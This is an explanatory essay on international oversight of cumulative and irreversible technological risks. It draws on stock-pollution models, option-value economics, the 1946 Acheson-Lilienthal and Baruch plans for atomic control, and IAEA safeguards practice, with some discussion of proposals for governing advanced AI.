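# Shared international oversight of cumulative and irreversible technological risks: what existing bodies show

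## Shared oversight, and what makes a risk cumulative or irreversible

Shared international oversight is the joint supervision, by several states, of an activity whose dangers reach beyond the country where it takes place. States usually do this through an oversight body, a standing institution they use to assess, monitor or limit the activity. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Other bodies deal with chemical weapons, disease outbreaks and the gases that destroy ozone. In recent years, governments and researchers have also discussed an oversight body for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

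All of these bodies deal with transboundary risks, which people create in one country and which can harm others. National law handles these risks badly because the government that could restrain the activity is often not the one whose citizens suffer. Transboundary risks are harder still to manage when the harm is cumulative, building up from many small contributions that don't look dangerous alone, or when it is irreversible. In either case, a body that waits for visible damage may act too late.

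### The tasks of an oversight body

An oversight body may have up to six tasks, but few have all of them. The UN System Chief Executives Board (2024), a forum of the heads of UN organisations, reviewed existing institutions in search of models for AI. Many of those it described do only one or two of the six tasks and leave the rest to others or undone.

| Task | What the body does | An example, and what that body lacks |
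|---|---|---|
| Assessing science | Establishes what experts know about the risk | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes assessments; it sets no emission limits |
| Setting standards | Writes rules or technical norms | The International Telecommunication Union writes technical standards; most are voluntary unless national law adopts them |
| Receiving declarations | Collects states' formal reports on their own materials, sites or activities | UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, collects four-yearly reports on its recommendations; it does not inspect |
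| Inspecting | Checks on the spot | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national aviation authorities; it cannot enforce its findings |
| Judging compliance | Decides whether a state has met its obligations | The IAEA can report a state's non-compliance; enforcement lies with the UN Security Council |
| Responding | Imposes penalties, gives help or coordinates an emergency | The Security Council can impose sanctions; in nuclear cases it relies on the IAEA's inspectors |

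Other papers classify the field differently. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, sorts proposals into seven institutional models, while *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) names five processes and separates auditing from verification. The seven models include joint research and the distribution of benefits, which are not oversight in themselves but matter a good deal as inducements to join.

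In civil aviation, several bodies share the tasks. ICAO's Council adopts standards by a two-thirds majority, and member states must comply unless they notify the organisation of their differences. ICAO then audits how well each state supervises its own airlines. It cannot penalise a state that fails, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can close American airspace to that country's flights. The arrangement for money laundering is even looser. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989, is not based on a treaty. Its members review one another, and according to the United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a bad review mainly harms a member's reputation.

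Even a single task, such as assessing risk, can be split between those who gather the data and those who analyse them. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* distinguishes UN risk assessments on this basis. For climate change, an international panel surveys the whole world. For famine, a UN-backed system assesses vulnerable countries one by one, and a score above a set level can trigger intervention. For epidemics, states assess themselves and report back. Self-reporting costs the UN little and draws on local knowledge, but reports arrive late or incomplete and vary in quality between countries.

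Separation makes agreement easier, since a panel that can only write reports threatens no government. It also creates gaps. There may be no rule-maker to act on an assessment, and an inspector's finding may go to a council that cannot agree on what to do.

### Risks that depend on a stock

A cumulative risk depends on a stock that many small contributions build up, and not on any single act. A simple equation describes the stock from one year to the next:

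S(t+1) = (1 − d) × S(t) + E(t)

Here S(t) is the stock at the start of year t, E(t) is what people add during the year, and d is the fraction that decays or that nature removes. Suppose the stock starts at zero, and each year people add 10 units and 2 percent decays.

At first little decays, and the stock grows by almost 10 a year. Because 2 percent of the stock decays each year, the amount lost rises as the stock grows, and growth slows. The stock approaches the level at which decay equals what people add, which is E/d = 10/0.02 = 500. After t years it is 500 × (1 − 0.98^t). If serious harm begins at 300, there is no sign of trouble for more than four decades, since the stock is 298.6 after 45 years and 302.6 after 46. If all emissions then stop, the stock shrinks by 2 percent a year and takes about 34 years to halve.

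The stock therefore keeps rising even if emissions stay constant. To hold it at 300, contributors must cut emissions by 40 percent, to the 6 units that decay each year. Smaller cuts only delay the point at which the stock passes 300. If contributors cut emissions by a fifth from year 20 onwards, the stock crosses 300 in year 63 instead of year 46 and keeps rising towards 400.

Whether a stock becomes a lasting problem depends mostly on its decay rate. With d at 50 percent, the same 10 units a year never build up beyond 20, and half of any stock disappears within a year of stopping. With d at zero, every unit stays permanently, so even small yearly additions will eventually reach any danger level. Real stocks seldom decay at a constant rate, so the equation is a simplification, but it still explains why a regulator who watches only yearly emissions can misjudge the danger.

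### Three kinds of irreversibility

Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if it fades too slowly to help those affected. Irreversibility is partly a matter of degree. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may one day grow there and look much the same, but have a different ecology. Three mechanisms matter for oversight, and what an oversight body can do once the harm has begun differs greatly between them.

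One kind of irreversibility comes from a stock that decays slowly, as in the example's 34-year wait. Stopping emissions works, but slowly, and people live with the damage in the meantime. Late action still helps, because each unit not emitted makes the later stock smaller.

A threshold is a level beyond which harm rises sharply or keeps itself going. Suppose the example also includes a natural process that begins once the stock reaches 300 and adds 8 units a year, as thawing ground might release more of a gas that warms it. Decay at that level removes only 6 units a year, so the stock grows toward 400 even if people emit nothing. If the process added only 5 units a year, the stock would fall back below 300 by itself. Whether an overshoot is recoverable or permanent can therefore depend on a quantity that scientists find hard to measure beforehand.

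Nobody can recall an organism that reproduces in the wild, a published recipe for a poison or a computer file that others have copied, because whoever made the first copy no longer controls how many exist. A single laboratory or upload may be enough to cause such a release, with no earlier accumulation, so a body that measures totals and averages would miss it. Inspection and containment have to come before the release, because a response afterwards can only limit the damage.

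A risk can be cumulative but reversible, like a pollutant that breaks down in weeks, or irreversible but not cumulative, like the escape of a virus. A risk can also become irreversible for social reasons, through what economists call lock-in, when investments and interests grow up around a technology until withdrawing it costs too much.

### The value of waiting, and its price

It seems sensible to learn more before making a decision that cannot be reversed. Two papers turned this intuition into a formal result. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving and developing natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests.

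*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later set out a version of the basic two-period model. A planner decides in each period whether to develop a piece of land, and development in the first period rules out preservation in the second. Uncertainty about future benefits resolves at the start of the second period. Planners who replace the uncertain benefits with their average overlook that only preservation lets them use the new information. Henry proved that such planners take irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

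For example, a new technology might yield a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but carry a 10 percent chance of a permanent loss of 150. After the first period, research would show whether the loss would occur.

- Deploying now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5.
- Waiting gives up the first 10. With 90 percent probability the research then clears the technology, which yields 10 in period two; otherwise nobody deploys it. That is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

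Immediate deployment would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 5 is better than nothing, but it would forgo the additional 4 gained by waiting. The OECD chapter calls this gain over the better of the two immediate choices (deploy now or never) quasi-option value.

Fisher's paper also shows why the information itself can never have negative value. Let A be the second-period payoff from developing and B the payoff from not developing. Someone who learns first and then chooses expects E[max(A, B)], while someone who must choose on averages expects max(E[A], E[B]). The second is never larger, because the informed planner can always do what the uninformed one would have done. But this result does not account for what is lost by waiting, which in the example is the 10 that period one would have brought. If the chance of the loss were below 1 in 14, about 7 percent, deploying now would be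 the better choice. The quality of the research matters as much. If it never raises a false alarm but catches a real danger only 71 percent of the time, waiting no longer has an advantage. If it teaches nothing, waiting is worth zero.

How people learn about harm is therefore the central question, and economists who model AI disagree about it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence of harm arrives over time, no matter how widely people use the technology. Under that assumption, gradual adoption is best because some sectors of the economy may be unable to switch back after a disaster. Faster growth in the technology's capabilities can justify slower adoption in their model, since the potential damage grows with those capabilities. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*,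 assumes instead that people discover harms only by using the technology.

The arithmetic changes on Gans's assumption that full use reveals whether a technology is harmful. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 per period and has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 40 per period. Deploying it has an expected value of 10 − 12 = −2 in the first period. A planner who can withdraw the technology will keep it only if it is harmless, so the second period has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Deployment is then worth 5 in total, compared with 0 for waiting. If the planner cannot withdraw the technology, deployment is worth −2 in each period, or −4 in total. Learning by use is therefore an argument for deploying quickly mainly where mistakes are reversible.

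*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats a limited pilot as a third choice besides deploying and waiting. The pilot costs something, but the company learns from it and can still decide later whether to make the larger commitment. A pilot is probably the right choice for many technologies. It helps less with a pathogen or a file that anyone can copy, because there may be no trial small enough to be safe.

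Delay can also have irreversible effects. A stock pollutant accumulates while governments wait for better science, but acting early commits money that can't be recovered to equipment that may prove unnecessary. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analyses the tension between these two irreversibilities, and theory alone does not settle which matters more. Saphores and Carr found no simple rule when uncertainty is small, but in their model it is best to curb emissions immediately when uncertainty is large enough.

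Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the objection much further. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure most disease and ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and for those who die during a delay, the loss is as irreversible as in a catastrophe. If people now alive can expect 40 more years without the technology and 1,400 with it, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97 percent. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, some delay often becomes worthwhile, but mostly of less than ten years.

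That 97 percent depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk under the same formula would be one in three. The formula also counts only people who already exist. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, but notes his earlier result that very long delays can be justified once those generations are counted. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, the opposite of Bostrom's practical conclusion. The 1974 result cannot settle this disagreement, since it requires only that each side quantify what would be learned and lost by delay.

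### Free riding and consent

Early action that is clearly worthwhile for the world as a whole may not be worthwhile for any single state. Suppose that 100 equal states produce the emissions in the stock example. If one of them stops emitting in the first year, the stock crosses 300 in year 47 instead of year 46. That state bears the whole cost of stopping, while all 100 get the extra year. Or suppose that a measure costs a state 1 and prevents harm worth 3, spread evenly over the 100 states. The state gets back only 0.03. If every state took the measure, each would pay 1 and gain 3, but each would do better still if the others paid and it did not. This is free riding, and it leads states to spend too little on prevention even when none of them is ignorant or malicious. Companies face a similar incentive. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a risky technology too fast because they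 bear only part of the damage.

How strongly states are tempted to leave the work to others depends on how their efforts combine. When the harm comes from a stock that accumulates, protection depends on the sum of what every state does, and each share looks negligible. With a dangerous pathogen, protection may depend on the least careful laboratory, so careful states have a reason to help careless ones. Sometimes a single capable state can protect everyone. According to *A system under stress*, by Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, states have a coordinated response ready when the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth passes 1 percent, but nothing comparable for a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat north, even though the collapse is far more likely. Part of the reason may be that deflecting an asteroid is a single project, while protecting the currents means changing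 what nearly every economy does. Incentives can also change when states know where the danger line is, an effect economists have tested in laboratory experiments.

Politics adds to the problem because governments pay for prevention immediately, while the benefit, if there is one, is a harm that does not happen, perhaps under a later government.

A national government can curb free riding with taxes or bans, but no comparable authority exists among states. International law generally binds a sovereign state only to obligations it has accepted, so any oversight starts with consent. IAEA inspectors work under agreements that each state has made with the agency, and ICAO's members may notify it where their rules differ from its standards. On AI, the United Nations report leaves any decision to begin a formal process to the member states. The Security Council is a partial exception because it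 can bind every UN member, but the members accepted that power when they joined, and any of the five permanent members can veto its use.

An international body's powers depend partly on what states consent to. States with something to hide have the least reason to agree to inspection, and those that agree can bargain over what inspectors may see. States therefore usually need something in return for accepting oversight. The IAEA gives technical help with peaceful nuclear uses to states that accept its checks, and in aviation, states that accept oversight gain access to other countries' airspace. These bargains work best when outsiders control something the reluctant state wants.

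### Tests of success

Four tests apply to every body, whatever it supervises.

**Participation** depends on whether the states that matter have joined and stayed. The share of the dangerous activity that the rules cover is a better measure of this than the number of members. The United Nations report found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, but the most capable models come from companies in a handful of states, and whether those states take part matters more to the risk.

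**Detection** means that the body, or someone else, discovers a breach or a growing danger early enough to act. A clean record is weak evidence of good detection, because a body that misses breaches has none to report. Breaches discovered by other means are more informative.

**Correction** covers whether the state changed its conduct, how long that took, and whether the body's action contributed to the change.

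**Harm avoided** is the test that ultimately matters and the hardest to apply, because it compares the world with one that nobody can observe. The Global Observatory argues more modestly that, for AI, assessors cannot tell whether a policy works unless they can compare risk levels from one year to the next. Researchers who study many treaties statistically try to go further and estimate what states would have done without an agreement. With a cumulative risk, a body can pass the other tests and still fail this one. In the stock example, full membership, honest reports and a prompt cut of one fifth in year 20 would still leave the stock above 300 in year 63.

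## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an oversight body that would control the world's uranium and run the most dangerous plants itself. The United Nations had just created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose international controls, and the American delegate needed a plan to bring to it. Five consultants to the State Department worked one out in little more than seven weeks. Among them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) sets out their plan. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that appointed the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

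### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants unanimously concluded that it would not be a sufficient safeguard for states to promise not to build atomic weapons and for international inspectors to check that they kept the promise. Most stages of atomic production are dual-use, meaning usable for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Separation plants extract uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion, and reactors turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which can also sustain one. Both materials can be used in power stations or bombs. An inspector in a lawful plant would therefore have to establish where the material was going and, ultimately, what the owner intended.

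Inspection would take many people. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, one type of factory for separating uranium-235. The inspectors would have to check individuals as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job, and expected Americans to resent the prying as much as anyone. They also argued that nobody can search intelligently for a factory without knowing of its operating principle, so a body that only policed the industry would soon fall behind it.

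The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave most weight to rivalry between states. If every state may run plants that are a short step from a bomb, each will suspect the others, and that suspicion gives it a reason to start a secret programme. More inspectors would not remove this motive. The IAEA later inspected plants that states own, so its record partly tests whether the report was too pessimistic about inspection.

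### Owning the dangerous steps

The plan relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can start a chain reaction. Thorium, the other useful element, needs uranium to start one, so whoever controlled uranium would control every later step in producing atomic energy.

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the ore, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium, and turning that material into a weapon. An international Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on these activities. It would own or lease the uranium, operate the mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and, under licence, build certain power reactors with fuel leased from the Authority.

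This division changed what an inspector had to prove. Finding a uranium mine is not evidence of cheating if states may mine for peaceful purposes, but if only the Authority may mine, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The consultants called this a "red light". As a rough illustration, suppose that 5 percent of states are cheating. If every state legally has a plutonium reactor, finding one leaves the probability that its owner is cheating at 5 percent. If instead reactors are forbidden, every cheat builds one, and only one honest state in a thousand has one, through some misunderstanding, then finding a reactor raises that probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or about 98 percent.

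The Authority would still have had to find any secret reactors. The consultants thought that the whole effort from mine to bomb was too large to hide, and that the Authority's geologists and engineers would notice much during their ordinary work. If the Authority had no right to enter a suspicious site, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the state to grant access. The Soviet bomb test of August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officials, suggests that the consultants were too confident, although no Authority was surveying Soviet territory at the time.

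A government might also seize the international plants on its own soil. The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend the plants, since a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed to spread plants and stockpiles across countries in a "strategic balance", so that a state which seized its share would gain no lead over the others. The Authority could thus give other states warning and time, but the response would be up to them. Spreading the plants this way would also have put dangerous ones in countries that had none.

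The plan's weakest technical point was denaturing, which meant adding another form of the same element to reactor fuel to make it useless in a bomb. The plan relied on this to let states run power reactors under licence. The consultants admitted that a skilled state could remove the additive, and estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Within weeks, public doubts led General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, to convene a group of the project's scientists to consider the question (State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Zaidi and Dafoe conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that relying on denaturing was misguided. Without it, the Authority would have had to run or closely supervise far more of the power industry, and states would have had to give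 up more to join.

### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept the Authority but allowed it to manage some dangerous activities without owning them. The consultants had left open what would happen once a violation was detected. Baruch proposed fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. He wanted a quick response because he thought a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

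Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft treaty that started from the weapons.

| | Consultants, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June | Gromyko, 19 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Production stops at a stage still to be negotiated | Production stops, and states dispose of existing bombs, once controls work | States destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
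| Violations | Other states respond to the warning | Agreed penalties, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto stays |

Gromyko's draft also provided for a committee under the Security Council to see that states kept to the agreement, but left its powers vague. According to a press report of July 1946, *Soviet's Proposal*, the Dutch delegate replied with a list of earlier prohibitions that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic". Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, thought the clause pointless, because if a state broke the treaty the others would be free to act anyway, even to the point of war. He seems right about war between great powers. The veto mattered more for lesser penalties, which states would want to impose together.

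On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved the main American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority had no way to impose a treaty on a great power that refused to join, and the Soviet Union could veto any action in the Security Council. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

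### Why it failed

The two governments argued most openly about the order of steps. The Americans wanted working controls before they gave up any bombs, and the Soviets wanted a ban on the bombs first. By August, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946), Gromyko was telling the Commission that nobody questioned the need for some kind of control. It might therefore seem that better negotiators could have settled the order.

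The order of steps was hard to agree on because the two sides had different things to lose if the agreement collapsed halfway. Under the American order, the United States would still have had its bombs and factories, and would have learned where the Soviet Union's uranium was. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviets had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of their research and of their ores, and that the plan required them to give up both at once. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with little more than a promise in return. The Americans could have built new bombs as long as they kept their plants and engineers, but the Soviets could not have hidden their mines again after foreigners had mapped them.

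Baruch inherited a sequence that favoured the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early survey of Soviet resources as a feature of his plan, but the consultants had already made raw materials the Authority's first task. They had also assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the scheme broke down during the transition. In January 1952 the Soviet delegation offered to let the ban and the controls take effect simultaneously, but no agreement followed. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by then, so this is only weak evidence about 1946, but it suggests that the sequence was not the only obstacle.

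The Soviet Union was even more secretive. Stalin opposed foreign missions of any kind on Soviet territory, and openness might have threatened his rule. He also had a military reason for secrecy, since a list of mines and laboratories could be used to choose targets, and several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. As Zaidi and Dafoe describe the dilemma, monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. The Americans also kept secrets, even from each other. In January 1946, US military planners assumed an arsenal of 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

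The United States seemed to have little to lose by delaying a deal while it was the only country with the bomb. Groves usually predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build one, partly because he believed that the United States and its allies could buy up the world's good uranium. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The sooner the monopoly was going to end, the less the United States would give up by making a deal. Truman believed Groves. The bomb also seemed to compensate for the rapid demobilisation of American troops while Soviet forces remained in Europe.

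Domestic politics explains the form of the American offer better than it explains the Soviet refusal. Truman appointed Baruch to satisfy Congress shortly after a Soviet spy scandal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and committed himself so publicly on the veto that he had little room to compromise. A more flexible delegate might have dropped the veto clause, but he would still have been asking Stalin to admit foreign geologists and hand over his uranium.

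There is evidence of bad faith on both sides. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had given up hope by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, nonetheless followed the talks closely. In November 1946 Molotov suggested adding an international control body to the Soviet proposal, though neither man necessarily thought an agreement possible or desirable. Insincerity is also hard to tell from prudence here, because a government that expects the talks to fail will keep building bombs, which gives the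 other side good reason to expect failure too.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, and think that only very different circumstances might have, such as equal military power or a Soviet leadership willing to accept a junior role. No one can prove this from a single case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Still, the causes were connected. The two sides disagreed so sharply about the order of steps because only one of them had bombs, and secrecy was more valuable to the Soviet Union for the same reason. The unequal starting position probably explains more of the failure than the other proposed causes do.

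### Small stocks, unequal partners

If the danger is a growing stock of weapons, 1946 was a good time to act, because the world had only a handful of bombs. The number was below 20 in 1947, but passed 100 in 1949 and 10,000 by 1959. An Authority that began work in 1946 would have had few weapons to remove and only one country's large plants to take over, before armies and industries had grown up around them.

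In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the bomb project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. The consultants accepted that no later agreement could make this knowledge secret again. They expected the science to spread and tried to control materials, which are scarce and bulky. Acheson's committee estimated that the disclosures needed for the first talks might save a capable rival up to one year of a five-year programme.

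The United States and the Soviet Union would have been closer to equal before either had a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on control. Bohr also appealed to Churchill, who thought him close to "mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. The project remained an official secret, so serious negotiation could begin only after the bomb had been used, when the United States had it and the Soviet Union was hurrying to build one.

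*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work on what nuclear history can teach about AI, including a proposal to revive the consultants' model of international control. One study in the review contrasts Baruch's failure with the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the study, the treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other. By the time they reached that equality, both had the large arsenals that the consultants had hoped to prevent.

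## The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear material

Since 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked what happens to nuclear material, while states and companies have owned and run the uranium mines and nuclear plants. The American consultants of 1946 had rejected this kind of arrangement as inadequate, and the agency's record is the best available test of whether they were right.

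### The treaty and the board

At first the agency inspected only what states chose to submit to it. Its work grew with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear bomb before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards, which are the accounting, surveillance and inspections meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

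In return, members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though without a deadline. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

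A board of 35 states supervises the agency. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and that the agency's general conference elects the other 22 members for two years. The board decides most questions by majority, so no single member can block a finding against itself or an ally.

If inspectors cannot confirm that a state has kept its agreement, the director general tells the board, which can find the state in non-compliance. Under the agency's statute, the board must then report the case to the UN Security Council, although it has sometimes waited many months to do so. The agency can withdraw technical help or suspend a member's privileges, but only the Council can impose UN sanctions or authorise force.

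### How inspectors follow the material

The process starts when the state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. The state must also send the agency the design of any new plant, beginning when it decides to build. Uranium ore is largely exempt. Full safeguards begin only when the uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched (enrichment raises the share of uranium-235).

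Each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator keeps a running account of the nuclear material in each area and usually stops once a year to measure what is there.

Inspectors cannot be at every plant all the time, so they leave seals and cameras in place. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and some seals hold a battery-powered circuit that logs each opening. Cameras record movements in storage halls and fuel ponds. The seals and cameras preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. If an inspector measured a hundred drums in March and finds every seal intact in June, the drums do not need to be measured again. If the seals are broken or the cameras have stopped, the March measurements are weak evidence of what the drums contain in June.

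During an inspection, inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, and take samples for laboratory analysis. Used reactor fuel gives off a faint blue glow under water, so inspectors can tell real fuel from a dummy by looking through a viewer held above the pond. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists the tricks that inspectors look for, including dummy fuel, records that overstate what a plant shipped out, and material borrowed from another plant for the visit.

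Finally, analysts at headquarters compare all of this with satellite images and other information, and the agency draws a yearly conclusion about each state. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 verification visits, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

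### How much material, and how quickly

The agency judges how large a loss of nuclear material matters using a unit called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for waste during manufacture. Its timeliness goals set how soon it aims to detect the loss of that amount.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
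|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal, or metal of highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

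The times in the third column assume that the state has already built its workshops and tested every other part of the bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the agency's principle that detection should take about as long as conversion. For metal, the monthly goal is too long to meet this principle. A state with everything ready could take plutonium the day after an inspection and have finished bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. Inspectors would discover the theft too late for other states to prevent the bomb.

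### What the accounts cannot show

At the end of each accounting period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A store that opens the year with 100 kg, receives 50, ships 60 and closes with 89 has 1 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF). Whether this is alarming depends on the plant. Most reactors hold fuel in solid assemblies that inspectors can count, so the MUF should be zero. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid to extract plutonium, handles liquids and powders. Some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error, so the MUF is rarely exactly zero, even if everyone is honest.

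The agency's glossary lists the expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing as 1 percent. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the planned capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, therefore has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Suppose analysts raise an alarm whenever the material unaccounted for exceeds 132 kg, which measurement error alone would cause in 5 percent of years. If someone steals 8 kg, the probability of an alarm rises only from 5 to about 6 percent. It reaches 95 percent only if the thief takes about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

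Balancing the account more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. With monthly balances and the same 1 percent error, each balance would cover 667 kg and have an uncertainty of less than 7 kg. The chance of noticing the loss of 8 kg in a single month would be about one in three. But with twelve tests a year, each with a 5 percent rate of false alarms, a plant that had lost nothing would still have at least one false alarm in 46 percent of years. A thief could also take the 8 kg over a year, at two-thirds of a kilogram a month, which is far too little for any single balance to reveal. The agency calls this protracted diversion, and it is a small-scale example of a cumulative risk.

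At large plants, the agency depends heavily on seals, cameras and its knowledge of the pipework, because a thief would have to remove the plutonium from the building as well as hide the loss in the accounts. The consultants of 1946 were right that such a plant is hard to inspect, but few countries have one.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Even perfect accounts cover only the plants that a state has declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding any diversion. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors far wider rights than any safeguards agreement had. Within months they uncovered a secret enrichment programme that employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings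 that inspectors had not visited.

Iraq had also planned to use the material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and make one bomb, hoping to finish before inspectors noticed. The bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work.

The safeguards agreement had always covered all of Iraq's nuclear material, but in practice the agency had checked whether declarations were correct and done little to establish whether they were complete. In 1993 it began a reform programme that led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state can sign. A state with a protocol in force must also report on its uranium mines, on research that uses no nuclear material, and on the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice,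 and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. If the agency finds no sign of secret nuclear work in one of these states, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use, which it first did in 1999. The protocol substantially repaired the inspection system, but the defect came to light only because of a war, and a state that wants to hide something can decline to sign.

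### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. After separation, some of the plutonium slowly turns into americium, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The agency's samples pointed to several operations over several years, and the plutonium did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same operation. North Korea had therefore probably separated more plutonium than it declared.

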